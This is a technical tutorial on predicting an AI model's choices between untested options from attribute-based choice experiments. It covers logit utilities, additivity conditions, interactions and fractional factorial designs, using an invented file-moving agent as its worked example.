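# Predicting an AI model's choices on untested options from attribute-based choice experiments

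## Options described by attributes, and the prediction problem

An attribute-based choice experiment tests what drives choices between options that can be described by the same few features. The experimenter asks a chooser to pick between some of the possible combinations of those features, and estimates from the answers how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. Market researchers run such experiments on shoppers, and economists use them to study food, health care and the environment. The chooser can also be an AI model, either a language model that answers "A" or "B" or an agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions. The main use is to predict choices on untested combinations. For example, someone who has tested an agent on forty combinations may want to know what it will do when it meets one of the thousands of others.

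### One utility for each option

The plainest way to measure preferences gives every option a number of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 500 short descriptions of states of the world, among them "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues put each question 20 times, ten times in each order, so that the result for a pair is a proportion and not a single answer. They then fitted a mean μ and a variance σ² for every outcome. The fitted probability of a choice of x over y is

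P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

The fitted utilities predict choices between known outcomes well. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they predicted 92.0% of the majority choices in pairs that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, against 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Both outcomes in each of these pairs already had utilities from their pairings with other outcomes, so the 92.0% figure measures how well 500 known outcomes fit on one scale. It doesn't measure how well the method predicts choices involving a new outcome, such as "You receive a canoe". Most readers would guess that the canoe's utility is close to the kayak's, but the fitted table has no row for the canoe, and the kayak's row contains only two numbers, neither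 of which records that a kayak is a boat. To score the canoe, the researchers would have to ask the model new questions. By default they use 2N log₂N comparisons for N outcomes, or about 18 per outcome when N is 500.

Two parts of the paper apply to outcomes that are not on the list. For outcomes of the form "N units of X", Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each good X. The curve gives utilities for untested quantities of a good, but only if other quantities of that good were tested. They also trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations as it processes the outcome's text. In small models the probes did little better than chance, and in larger ones they came close to the accuracy of the per-outcome fit. A probe could in principle score an untested outcome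 such as the canoe, but it requires the model's activations, which outsiders can't access for most commercial models, and it gives a single score with no breakdown by feature.

Transport planners met the same difficulty fifty years earlier. In the early 1970s the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway, BART, and there were no records of trips on it from which to predict its use. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that his team modelled individual travellers' choices as a response to features of each way of travelling, such as the waiting time or the number of blocks to a bus stop. A railway that is not yet running also has such features, so the team could use the model to forecast BART's share of trips. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the observed share in 1975 was 6.2%.

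McFadden himself discounted this striking result. His team had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once the trains ran, so the predicted total was right "for the wrong reasons". A single accurate total is weak evidence that the estimated effects of individual features are correct, because errors in those estimates can offset one another.

### Attributes, levels, part-worths and utility

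An *attribute* is a feature of an option, such as its cost. A *level* is one of the values the attribute can take, such as high. A *profile* is one option, described by one level of every attribute. In *Conjoint Choice Experiments*, Haaijer and Wedel describe how the researcher builds profiles from attributes at set levels, and respondents repeatedly choose one profile from a small set instead of rating or ranking all the profiles.

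A *part-worth* is the amount that one level of one attribute adds to the *utility* of an option. If a profile x has levels x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_k on its k attributes, and w₁(x₁) is the part-worth of its level on the first attribute, then

U(x) = w₁(x₁) + w₂(x₂) + … + w_k(x_k)

This additive rule is an assumption and can fail. Utility here means only the number a fitted model assigns to an option, where options with higher numbers are chosen more often. Mazeika and colleagues also take the good fit of their utility model as evidence that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Forecasting choices does not depend on whether they are right.

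To get from utilities to a choice between options A and B, the standard formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Equal utilities give 50%. A lead of 1 gives A about 73% of the choices, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Turned round, the formula becomes simpler. The *log-odds* of a choice is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and

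ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = U(A) − U(B)

Part-worths are measured in log-odds and add up on that scale, not as percentages. A part-worth that changes a 50% choice probability substantially will barely change one that is already 98%. Any level that A and B share cancels when one option's total is subtracted from the other's.

The formula can be derived by assuming that an option's full appeal is U plus a random term, and that the chooser takes whichever option has the larger total. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) states that if the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a slight skew), the choice probabilities take this "logit" form. Normally distributed terms lead instead to the Φ formula that Mazeika and colleagues used. Utilities enter the formula only relative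 to the spread of the random terms, so if two choosers have the same priorities, the one who answers more erratically gets smaller part-worths in the same proportions.

### Where the method came from

The attributes and part-worths came from marketing. According to *A short history of conjoint analysis* in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, the marketing professor Paul Green saw just before 1970 that a 1964 article by Luce and Tukey on "conjoint measurement" might help explain how buyers make complex purchases. He and Vithala Rao published their version in 1971, and Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, called it a first attempt to explore what the technique could do for measuring preferences in marketing research. Early studies had people sort or rate cards that each showed a full profile. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*,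 point out that people's rankings generally break one or more axioms of the underlying theory, conjoint measurement, and that the theory has no account of error for judging how many violations are too many.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed random utility theory in 1927 for choices between two things. McFadden extended it to larger sets and gave it a basis in economic theory in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper from November 1972 that was published in 1974. In *Design and Analysis of Simulated Consumer Choice or Allocation Experiments* (1983), Louviere and Woodworth combined random utility with conjoint analysis by asking people to choose among designed profiles and estimating the part-worths from those choices with McFadden's logit model. The combined method is called both "choice-based conjoint analysis" and "discrete choice experiment",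 but Louviere and colleagues object to the first name because the method is based on random utility theory, not conjoint measurement. A disagreement about the source of the randomness matters more for AI models. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, psychologists took individual choice to be inherently probabilistic, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the analyst could not observe. The psychologists' reading is more natural for a language model, which can give different answers when asked the same question 20 times.

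### How much the attributes save

Six attributes with four levels each give 4⁶ = 4,096 possible profiles, which form 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs. Fitting each option separately, as in *Utility Engineering*, would require estimating 4,096 means and 4,096 variances. The paper's default number of comparisons would be 98,304, or nearly two million questions at 20 per comparison.

The additive rule has 18 parameters to estimate. Only differences in utility affect a choice, so the utility of one level in each attribute can be set to zero, which leaves three part-worths for each of the six attributes. These are the main-effect parameters. A main effect is the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over the levels of the others. Estimating all 18 parameters requires at least 18 distinct comparisons, and more in practice because the answers are noisy.

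An experimenter who suspects that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another can add interactions. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair takes 3 × 3 = 9 parameters, so all the two-way interactions add 135. This brings the total to 153, still a small fraction of the 4,096 profiles. Adding the interactions among three or more attributes raises the total to 4,095, one parameter for every profile except the one that serves as zero, which is no simpler than listing a value for each profile. The method therefore reduces the number of parameters only by leaving out most of the interactions, and the reduction is useful only if the omitted interactions are small.

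Outside the tested set, the score covers only new combinations of tested levels. A fifth level of cost has no part-worth, and neither does a feature that the experimenter did not vary. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from a ceramic mug to an asteroid strike and share no obvious set of attributes. For a list like that, using a separate utility for each option is reasonable.

### An example with four attributes

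Suppose that an agent has to move a company's files to a new server and can go about it in several ways. The ways differ in speed (T), in whether the user has approved them (P), in cost (C) and in reversibility (R). Each attribute has two levels, coded +1 for the better and −1 for the worse, and the utility of a way of doing the task is

U = 0.4T + 1.0P + 0.3C + 0.6R

The example and its coefficients are invented. With this coding, the part-worth of "approved" is +1.0 and that of "not approved" is −1.0, so moving from the worse level to the better one adds twice the coefficient.

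| Attribute | Better level (+1) | Worse level (−1) | Coefficient | Utility gained from worse to better | Predicted choices for the better option if nothing else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (T) | fast | slow | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| User approval (P) | approved | not approved | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Cost (C) | cheap | dear | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Reversibility (R) | reversible | irreversible | 0.6 | 1.2 | 77% |

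Four attributes of two levels make 16 profiles and 120 pairs, and the four coefficients give a prediction for each pair. Let option A be slow, approved, dear and reversible, and let option B be fast, not approved, cheap and reversible. Then

U(A) = −0.4 + 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9

U(B) = 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3

The difference is 0.6, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) is 0.646, so the agent should pick the approved way about 65% of the time. Reversibility doesn't affect this prediction because both options have it. If every coefficient were twice as large, the 16 profiles would rank in the same order, but the prediction for this pair would rise to 77%.

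If option A becomes irreversible and B stays the same, A's utility falls by 1.2 to −0.3, and the predicted probability of choosing A drops to 35%. Approval still has the largest coefficient of the four, but B's advantages in speed, cost and reversibility now add up to 2.6, which exceeds A's advantage of 2.0 in approval. Approval would outweigh the other three attributes together only if its coefficient were above 1.3.

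## The additive rule and when it can hold

An experimenter can fit part-worths to any set of choices, even if the chooser's preferences are not additive. The additive rule allows only some rankings of the profiles, and some ordinary preferences produce rankings it does not allow. These restrictions are easiest to see without noise, so we assume for now that the chooser has a fixed ranking of all the profiles, possibly with ties, and always picks the higher-ranked one.

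### Preferential independence

When an additive agent compares two options, the levels they share cancel. If it prefers a fast, expensive way of moving files to a slow, cheap one when both are reversible, it must have the same preference when both are irreversible. This property is called *preferential independence*, and it means that the ranking of options that differ only on some attributes does not depend on the levels they share on the rest. An additive agent satisfies it for every single attribute and every group of attributes.

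Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example where the additive rule fails. Someone is planning dinner for tonight and tomorrow, with chicken or steak on each night. They rank the plans from best to worst: steak then chicken, chicken then steak, steak twice, chicken twice. If they are having chicken tomorrow, they prefer steak tonight, but if they are having steak tomorrow, they prefer chicken tonight. An additive rule would have to give "steak tonight" both a larger and a smaller part-worth than "chicken tonight", which is impossible. An experimenter could make the rule fit by adding a third attribute, "different dishes", but that attribute is itself an interaction between the two nights.

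Failures are harder to spot when the better level of every single attribute stays better throughout. Take the invented file-moving agent again, and suppose that it cares more about reversibility among approved ways than among unapproved ones:

U = 0.4T + 1.0P + 0.3C + 0.6R + 0.5PR

Reversible still beats irreversible everywhere, by 2.2 among approved ways and by 0.2 among unapproved ones. Now compare two ways of equal cost (leaving cost out of the totals):

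| | Both approved | Both not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, irreversible | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Slow, reversible | 1.7 | −1.3 |

The agent chooses the slow, reversible option when the user has approved both options and the fast, irreversible one when the user has approved neither. No part-worths for speed and reversibility can produce both choices. An experimenter who only checked preferences on each attribute separately, such as fast over slow or approved over unapproved, would have missed this conflict.

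### Cancellation conditions

Even full preferential independence is not always enough. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, prints two small tables of invented results from a memory experiment, which serve equally well as scores for nine ways of moving the files. Higher scores are better. This table is compatible with part-worths:

| | Dear | Moderate | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
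| **Fast** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Medium** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Slow** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

This one is not, although it differs only in the slow, cheap cell:

| | Dear | Moderate | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Medium** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Slow** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In both tables, faster beats slower at every cost and cheaper beats dearer at every speed, so both satisfy preferential independence. They differ on *double cancellation*. In both, fast-moderate beats medium-cheap (0.70 against 0.65) and medium-dear beats slow-moderate (0.45 against 0.35). If the scores came from a ranking with part-worths w, then

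w(fast) + w(moderate) > w(medium) + w(cheap)

w(medium) + w(dear) > w(slow) + w(moderate)

Add the two lines. "Medium" and "moderate" now appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

w(fast) + w(dear) > w(slow) + w(cheap)

So fast-dear has to beat slow-cheap. Fast-dear scores 0.50, so it wins when slow-cheap scores 0.40 but not when slow-cheap scores 0.55. In the second case, no choice of part-worths can make the additive rule fit.

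For the table that passes, part-worths of 0, 2 and 3 for dear, moderate and cheap, and 0, 4 and 6 for slow, medium and fast, put the nine options in the right order, including the tie between fast-dear and medium-moderate. Part-worths of 0, 3 and 4 for cost and 0, 5 and 8 for speed give the same order. Even after the zero and unit are chosen, more than one set of part-worths generally fits a ranking of finitely many options. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* is a study of the cases in which only one set fits.

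In *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) counted the rankings of a two-attribute table that have no ties and respect the order of levels on both attributes, and how many of those rankings can be reproduced by some set of part-worths. Comparing the two counts shows how demanding the additive rule is.

| Levels of the two attributes | Rankings that respect both orders | Rankings with part-worths | Share |
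|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% |

When one of the two attributes has only two levels, they proved, every such ranking has part-worths. A pass on a table of that size is therefore no evidence for additivity beyond the consistent order of the levels, whereas a pass on a 4 × 4 table rules out a good deal. (The shares are not estimates of how often real choosers are additive, because nobody draws preferences at random from the list.)

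Double cancellation is one of a family of conditions on two equally long lists of profiles, where each level appears as often in one list as in the other. An additive rule gives both lists the same total utility, so if the profiles are paired off, one from each list, the chooser cannot prefer the first list's profile in some pairs and be indifferent in all the others. Preferential independence covers lists of two profiles, and double cancellation covers lists of three. Fishburn proves that for a finite set of profiles, part-worths exist exactly when the chooser satisfies the condition for lists of every length. No fixed length is enough for all finite sets, and Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) describe the full system for sets of any size as an infinite sequence of conditions.

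The longer lists matter even in small tables. Mallows and Vanderbei found 167 rankings of a 3 × 4 table that have no part-worths, and eight of these pass every double-cancellation test. They listed the patterns behind the failures and hoped the list was complete, since it also covered the failures in 4 × 4 and 3 × 5 tables. But 40 rankings of the 3 × 6 table failed in ways that were not on the list.

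There is no need to check the conditions one by one, because each observed preference is an inequality between sums of part-worths, and a computer can search for part-worths that satisfy all the inequalities at once. Mallows and Vanderbei used linear programming to find the part-worths that make the smallest gap between neighbouring options as large as possible. If this gap is positive, these part-worths fit all the observed preferences. If it is zero, some of the inequalities contradict each other when added together, as they did in the table that fails.

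Two classic papers need far fewer conditions because they assume much richer attributes. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) assumes that attributes vary continuously. It relies on a theorem about when three families of curves in a plane can be turned into three families of parallel straight lines. If the attributes are speed and cost, the three families are the lines of equal speed, the lines of equal cost and the curves of equal preference. Utility is additive if re-spacing the two axes can turn the preference curves into parallel straight lines. *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (Luce and Tukey, 1964) derives additive utilities for two attributes by algebra. It assumes that any change on one attribute has an exact counterpart on the other, and double cancellation is then the main further condition. When at least three continuous attributes matter to the chooser,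 preferential independence for every group of attributes is sufficient without double cancellation. A suite with three or four levels per attribute has no "slightly cheaper" option that would exactly compensate for "slightly slower", so the long list of conditions still applies to it.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction on one scale may be absent on another. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a drive of 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h shortens the trip by 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h shortens it by only about 14. The effect of an extra 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed when measured in minutes, but not when measured in km/h.

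Multiplication is the most useful case. Suppose that an option's utility is its speed value times its cost value. Slow has a value of 1 and fast 3, while expensive has a value of 1 and cheap 2. The utilities are then 1 for slow and expensive, 2 for slow and cheap, 3 for fast and expensive, and 6 for fast and cheap. Being fast adds 2 to an expensive option and 4 to a cheap one, which is an interaction. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so on the log scale being fast adds ln 3, or about 1.10, in both cases. Taking logarithms doesn't change which of two positive numbers is larger, so the ranking is additive even though the utilities are not. As Fishburn stresses, if part-worths exist, this means only that at least one of the functions that reproduce the ranking is a sum.

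This works only with positive values. If "not approved" had a value of 0, every unapproved option would score 0 regardless of its speed or price, and a negative value would reverse the ranking of the speeds.

The change of scale does not preserve the choice probabilities. If the products themselves go into the logit formula, the agent picks fast over slow 88% of the time when both options are expensive and 98% of the time when both are cheap. An additive rule must use the same lead for fast over slow in both cases, and the average lead of 3 gives 95%.

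Even when an additive ranking exists, a rule built from average effects does not always recover it. Suppose utility is proportional to the product of three values: speed (1 or 3), reversibility (1 or 4) and approval (1 or 13). An option that is only approved scores 13 and ranks above one that is fast and reversible but not approved, which scores 12. The average effects are 35 for speed, 42 for reversibility and 60 for approval, so adding them puts the fast, reversible option ahead by 77 to 60. Adding logarithms instead gives the correct ranking, with 2.56 for approval and 2.48 for the other two together. An experimenter who has reason to expect the attributes to multiply can therefore do better by fitting on a different scale than by fitting a plain sum.

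Loftus turned this into a warning for psychologists. Suppose that people's recall drops more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. This doesn't show that forgetting is faster there, because recall is only an indicator of how much information is left in memory, and the curve that connects the two is usually unknown. Depending on which plausible curve is correct, forgetting could be faster in that condition, equally fast in both, or slower.

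An interaction is *removable* if some monotone rescaling (a change of scale that keeps all values in the same order) makes the table additive. In a *crossover*, the level that ranks higher in one row or column ranks lower in another, as with the two dinners. No monotone rescaling can remove a crossover, because doing so would change the order of the values. Wagenmakers and colleagues state that crossovers are the only nonremovable interactions, which is true of the two-by-two tables they discuss but not of larger ones. The 3 × 3 table that fails double cancellation contains no crossover, but as Loftus notes, no monotone rescaling makes it additive.

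When two attributes have two levels each, coded +1 and −1, switching an attribute to its better level changes utility by twice its own coefficient, plus or minus twice the interaction coefficient. If the interaction coefficient is smaller in size than both main coefficients, this change has the same sign at both levels of the other attribute, so the interaction is removable. *Buy three but get only two* extends this point to every effect in a two-by-two analysis, showing that the smallest is always uninterpretable, whether it is the interaction or a main effect.

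The agent's 0.5PR term looks harmless by this check because 0.5 is less than both 0.6 and 1.0. Rescaling can remove the term in a table of approval and reversibility alone. Once speed is included, the term makes the agent's choice between a fast, irreversible option and a slow, reversible one reverse when approval changes, and no rescaling removes that reversal. Checking attributes two at a time can therefore miss an interaction that changes which option the agent chooses.

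Psychologists can rescale their measurements to remove an interaction because they care about the hidden quantity behind them, but someone forecasting choice frequencies must use log-odds, the scale fixed by the logit formula. If there is an interaction on that scale, the additive rule will get some frequencies wrong even when rescaling could remove the interaction, though it may still correctly predict which option is chosen most often.

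Comparing two options also provides information that rating each one separately does not. Birnbaum (1974) had people rate how likeable a person described by two adjectives would be. The ratings showed interactions between the adjectives, but rescaling the ratings could have removed them. He then asked for judgments of the difference in likeableness between two such people. The order of those judgments was inconsistent with additive models, so he concluded that the interactions were real and not produced by the rating scale.

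### Choosers that make no trade-offs

An additive rule seems to assume that enough speed can make up for some cost, so one might expect it to fail for a chooser that never compromises. The standard example of such a chooser follows a *lexicographic* rule, named after dictionary order. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) defines this rule as choosing the option that is better on the most important attribute, and looking at the next attribute only if the two options are equal on the first. An advantage on a less important attribute therefore can't make up for a disadvantage on a more important one.

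A rule that compares options on one attribute first and uses each later attribute only to break ties can be written as a sum of part-worths if every attribute has finitely many levels. For example, if approval comes first, reversibility second and speed third, and each has two levels, the better levels can have part-worths of 4, 2 and 1 respectively, and the worse levels 0.

| Approved (4) | Reversible (2) | Fast (1) | Utility |
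|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| yes | yes | no | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 |
| yes | no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

Part-worths of 4, 2 and 1 produce exactly the lexicographic ranking because each is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. When attributes have more levels, the weights have to fall faster from one attribute to the next. For six attributes with levels scored 0 to 3, multipliers of 1,024, 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 are enough. Fishburn proves more generally that lexicographic utilities on a finite set imply additive ones, but not the reverse.

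When there are few attributes, an additive rule can produce a lexicographic ranking without extreme weights. In the original four-attribute example, raising the coefficient of approval from 1.0 to 1.6 and that of reversibility from 0.6 to 0.8 would make the agent's ranking lexicographic. An analyst who sees only the fitted coefficients could easily mistake it for an agent that trades attributes off against one another.

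Goswami and colleagues report that researchers who run choice experiments on health care sometimes delete responses that look lexicographic, because such preferences are discontinuous. Deleting them is unnecessary for predicting choices between combinations of tested levels. The discontinuity matters when an attribute can vary by tiny amounts. A strictly lexicographic chooser who puts cost first will take an option that is one cent cheaper, however the options differ otherwise, and no finite weight on each cent can guarantee that choice. A lexicographic chooser and one who uses finite weights can therefore make the same choices when cost is either "cheap" or "expensive", but choose differently when the options are only a cent apart.

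Real choosers might ignore such small differences, and a rule that does so can violate additivity. Goswami and colleagues describe one that Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, in which the chooser goes by the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than a threshold, and otherwise by the next attribute. Suppose that quality comes first, with a threshold of 1 point, and price comes second. Option A has quality 1 and the lowest price, B has quality 2 and a middle price, and C has quality 3 and the highest price. The chooser takes A over B and B over C on price, because the quality gaps don't exceed the threshold, but takes C over A on quality, because that gap is 2 points. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function, additive or otherwise, can represent them. Tversky found some cycles like this in people's choices between gambles, but more recent experiments have not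 conclusively confirmed them.

### Noisy choosers and untested profiles

All these conditions apply to a ranking, but a language model's ranking has to be inferred from proportions of its answers. In the table that fails double cancellation, the failure depends on 0.55 being higher than 0.50. If those scores were proportions from 20 answers each, they would differ by a single answer. The axioms do not account for error, but *The monotonic linear model* (2024) offers a statistical test for removable interactions.

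The axioms also don't specify how often a noisy chooser picks the better option. Debreu treated random choice and independent attributes as two separate situations, and part-worths on the log-odds scale must meet the requirements of both. Preferential independence requires only that the chooser pick fast over slow more than half the time, whatever levels the two options share. This condition would still hold if fast won 60% of the time among expensive options and 95% among cheap ones, whereas the additive logit model requires the same percentage in both cases.

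A chooser can easily meet the weaker demand and fail the stronger one, so an additive ranking doesn't guarantee accurate percentages. Suppose a model follows the lexicographic rule above but picks the wrong option 5% of the time in every pair. Its majority choices fit the part-worths 4, 2 and 1 perfectly. Its log-odds of picking the right option are ln 19, or about 2.94, in every pair. An option that is only approved and one that is only reversible therefore each lead the worst option by 2.94. The formula gives these two options equal utility and predicts a 50% split between them, but the model picks the approved one 95% of the time.

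Fitting several rules and keeping the best fit won't necessarily show which rule the chooser follows. Corstjens and Gautschi (1983), in *Conjoint Analysis*, compared axiom tests with fitting procedures for two ways of combining three attributes, x + y + z and x(y + z), and got several conflicting diagnoses.

Even without noise, one violation of a cancellation condition shows that no part-worths reproduce the chooser's ranking, while passing every test shows only that part-worths exist for the profiles in the suite. The two 3 × 3 tables agree on eight of their nine cells. Some part-worths fit those eight options exactly, and every set that does places slow-cheap below fast-dear. That prediction is right in one table and wrong in the other, and testing only the eight options cannot show which table is the chooser's. With 40 of 4,096 profiles tested, the other 4,056 are untested cells like this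 one.

Fishburn recommends deliberately trying to construct a violation of additivity, since a failed attempt makes the assumption more credible. For a suite meant to predict choices, this means including some test profiles where the additive rule seems most likely to fail, such as an unapproved but very fast option, as well as profiles that make the part-worths easy to estimate.

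## Choosing the combinations to test

The designer of a suite decides what to vary, which effects to estimate from the answers, which profiles to use, and how to pair them. It helps to make these decisions in that order. Eight profiles can be ideal for estimating one list of effects and useless for another, and poor pairing can lose information that well-chosen profiles would have given.

### Attributes and effects

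An attribute belongs in the suite if it varies among the options the model will face and could plausibly change its choice. Researchers keep the list of attributes short when they test people. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. To keep the comparison manageable, they used only three attributes with two levels each: the aim (innovation or safety), the regulator (government or firms) and the scope (national or international). These make eight profiles, few enough to use them all. Fatigue isn't a concern with a language model, so descriptions can be longer, but each additional two-level attribute doubles the number of profiles.

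Some features belong to the situation rather than to the options. Lundgren and Tallberg ran their comparisons separately for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Both proposals in a pair concerned the same setting, so the setting alone couldn't explain a choice between them, but it changed the effect of another attribute. Respondents favoured government over private authority for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. For the file-moving agent, one such feature might be whether the files have backups. If the experimenter tests only files with backups, the part-worths may not apply to files without them.

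The next decision is which effects to estimate. The agent's four attributes have four main effects and six two-way interactions. Comparing n profiles gives at most n − 1 independent differences in utility, so estimating all ten effects takes at least 11 profiles. Eight profiles give seven differences, which is enough to estimate the four main effects and leaves three over.

### Half of the sixteen profiles

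A *fractional factorial design* is a subset of all possible profiles, chosen so that the experimenter can still estimate the effects on the list. The statistician David Finney introduced such designs in 1945 for agricultural trials. The experimenter can build one for the agent by writing out the eight combinations of speed (T), approval (P) and cost (C), and setting reversibility (R) by the rule R = T×P×C.

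| Profile | T | P | C | R = T×P×C | Way of moving the files | T×C | P×R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | fast, approved, cheap, reversible | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | − | fast, approved, dear, irreversible | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | fast, not approved, cheap, irreversible | + | + |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | fast, not approved, dear, reversible | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | slow, approved, cheap, irreversible | − | − |
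| 6 | − | + | − | + | slow, approved, dear, reversible | + | + |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | slow, not approved, cheap, reversible | − | − |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | slow, not approved, dear, irreversible | + | + |

Each level appears in four profiles, and for any two attributes, each of the four combinations of levels appears in two profiles. For example, two of the four fast profiles and two of the four slow ones are approved, so a preference for approval can't be mistaken for a preference for speed.

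The last two columns are identical, which is the price of leaving out half the profiles. *Aliasing* is the situation in which a design cannot tell two effects apart because they vary together in the tested profiles. All the aliases follow from the rule that built the design. Every code is +1 or −1, so its square is 1, and multiplying both sides of R = T×P×C by R gives

T×P×C×R = 1 for all eight profiles

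Multiplying this line by one attribute gives the aliases of the main effects:

T = P×C×R,  P = T×C×R,  C = T×P×R,  R = T×P×C

Multiplying it by two attributes gives the aliases of the two-way interactions:

T×C = P×R,  T×P = C×R,  T×R = P×C

The seven differences are therefore four main effects, each mixed with a three-way interaction, and three mixtures of two-way interactions. No pairing of these eight profiles can separate T×C from P×R, because whenever one product differs between the two options, the other does too.

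Suppose the agent's utility includes the extra term 0.5PR from the earlier example. An analyst who fits a T×C term instead will find a coefficient of 0.5 and match the agent's choices among the eight tested profiles perfectly. In the eight untested profiles, T×C and P×R have opposite signs, so the two models can predict different choices. For example, consider two fast, approved options, one cheap but irreversible and the other expensive but reversible. With the true P×R term, their utilities are 0.6 and 2.2, and the agent picks the cheap one 17% of the time. With the mistaken T×C term, the utilities are 1.6 and 1.2, and the analyst predicts that the agent will pick the cheap one 60% of the time. More answers about the same eight profiles would make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it. To find out which interaction is real, the analyst has to test some of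 the other eight profiles.

### Resolution

The *resolution* of a design like this one is the number of attributes in the shortest product that has the same value in every profile. Here the only such product is T×P×C×R, so the resolution is IV.

| Resolution | What the experimenter can estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects, provided that there are no two-way interactions | Seven attributes in 8 of 128 profiles |
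| IV | Main effects even if there are two-way interactions, but the interactions only in mixtures | Four attributes in 8 of 16 profiles |
| V | Main effects and every two-way interaction, provided that there are no interactions of three or more attributes | Five attributes in 16 of 32 profiles |

(Resolution IV also needs the three-way interactions to be negligible, since they are mixed with the main effects.)

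Two designs with the same number of profiles can differ in resolution. Street and Burgess's *Optimal and Near-Optimal Pairs for the Estimation of Effects in 2-level Choice* lists two sets of eight profiles for four attributes. One is the half fraction above. In the other, the product of three attributes is constant and the fourth varies freely, which gives resolution III. If the agent's experimenter built such a set with C = P×R and compared profiles within it, the 0.5PR term would be added to the estimated coefficient of cost. That estimate would be 0.8 instead of the true 0.3, which would put cost above reversibility, at 0.6. The half fraction with R = T×P×C avoids this error without adding profiles.

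With four attributes, testing half of the profiles can't achieve resolution V, because that requires a product of at least five attributes. With five attributes, setting the fifth to the product of the other four selects 16 of the 32 profiles. These give 15 independent differences, one for each of the five main effects and ten two-way interactions.

The same scheme works for attributes with four levels. Street and Burgess replace each one with two artificial two-level attributes, whose four combinations stand for the four levels, and make sure the design can also estimate the interaction between the two. Six four-level attributes have 18 main-effect parameters, too many to estimate from 16 profiles. A suitable set of 32 profiles is enough, but it leaves only 13 differences for checking the 135 two-way interaction parameters.

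### Pairing each profile with its mirror image

An answer reveals something about an attribute only if the two options differ on it, since shared levels cancel. The most informative partner for a profile might therefore be its mirror image, which has the opposite level on every attribute. In the half fraction the mirror images are already there: 1 goes with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. With coefficients t, p, c and r, the log-odds of choosing the first profile in each pair over the second are

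- 1 over 8: 2(t + p + c + r) = 4.6
- 2 over 7: 2(t + p − c − r) = 1.0
- 3 over 6: 2(t − p + c − r) = −1.8
- 4 over 5: 2(t − p − c + r) = −0.6

Adding all four lines gives 8t = 3.2, so t is 0.4. Adding the first two and subtracting the last two gives 8p = 8, so p is 1.0. The other two coefficients can be found the same way. Real answers would be noisy, but each of the four estimates uses every answer.

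Street, Bunch and Moore (2001), in *Optimal designs for 2^k paired comparison experiments*, showed that mirror-image pairs are optimal for estimating main effects, among designs that use all pairs with the same number of differing attributes equally often. With four attributes, this design has eight pairs covering all 16 profiles. Street and Burgess proved that the four pairs above are just as efficient. Attributes with more than two levels have no exact opposites, but Nyarko's (2019) corresponding rule for models with only main effects is that the options in a pair should differ in every attribute.

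Mirror-image pairs carry no information about two-way interactions. The proof takes two lines:

The mirror image of a profile has −T and −P in place of T and P, and (−T)×(−P) = T×P.

A term b·T×P therefore adds the same amount to both options, and cancels in U(A) − U(B).

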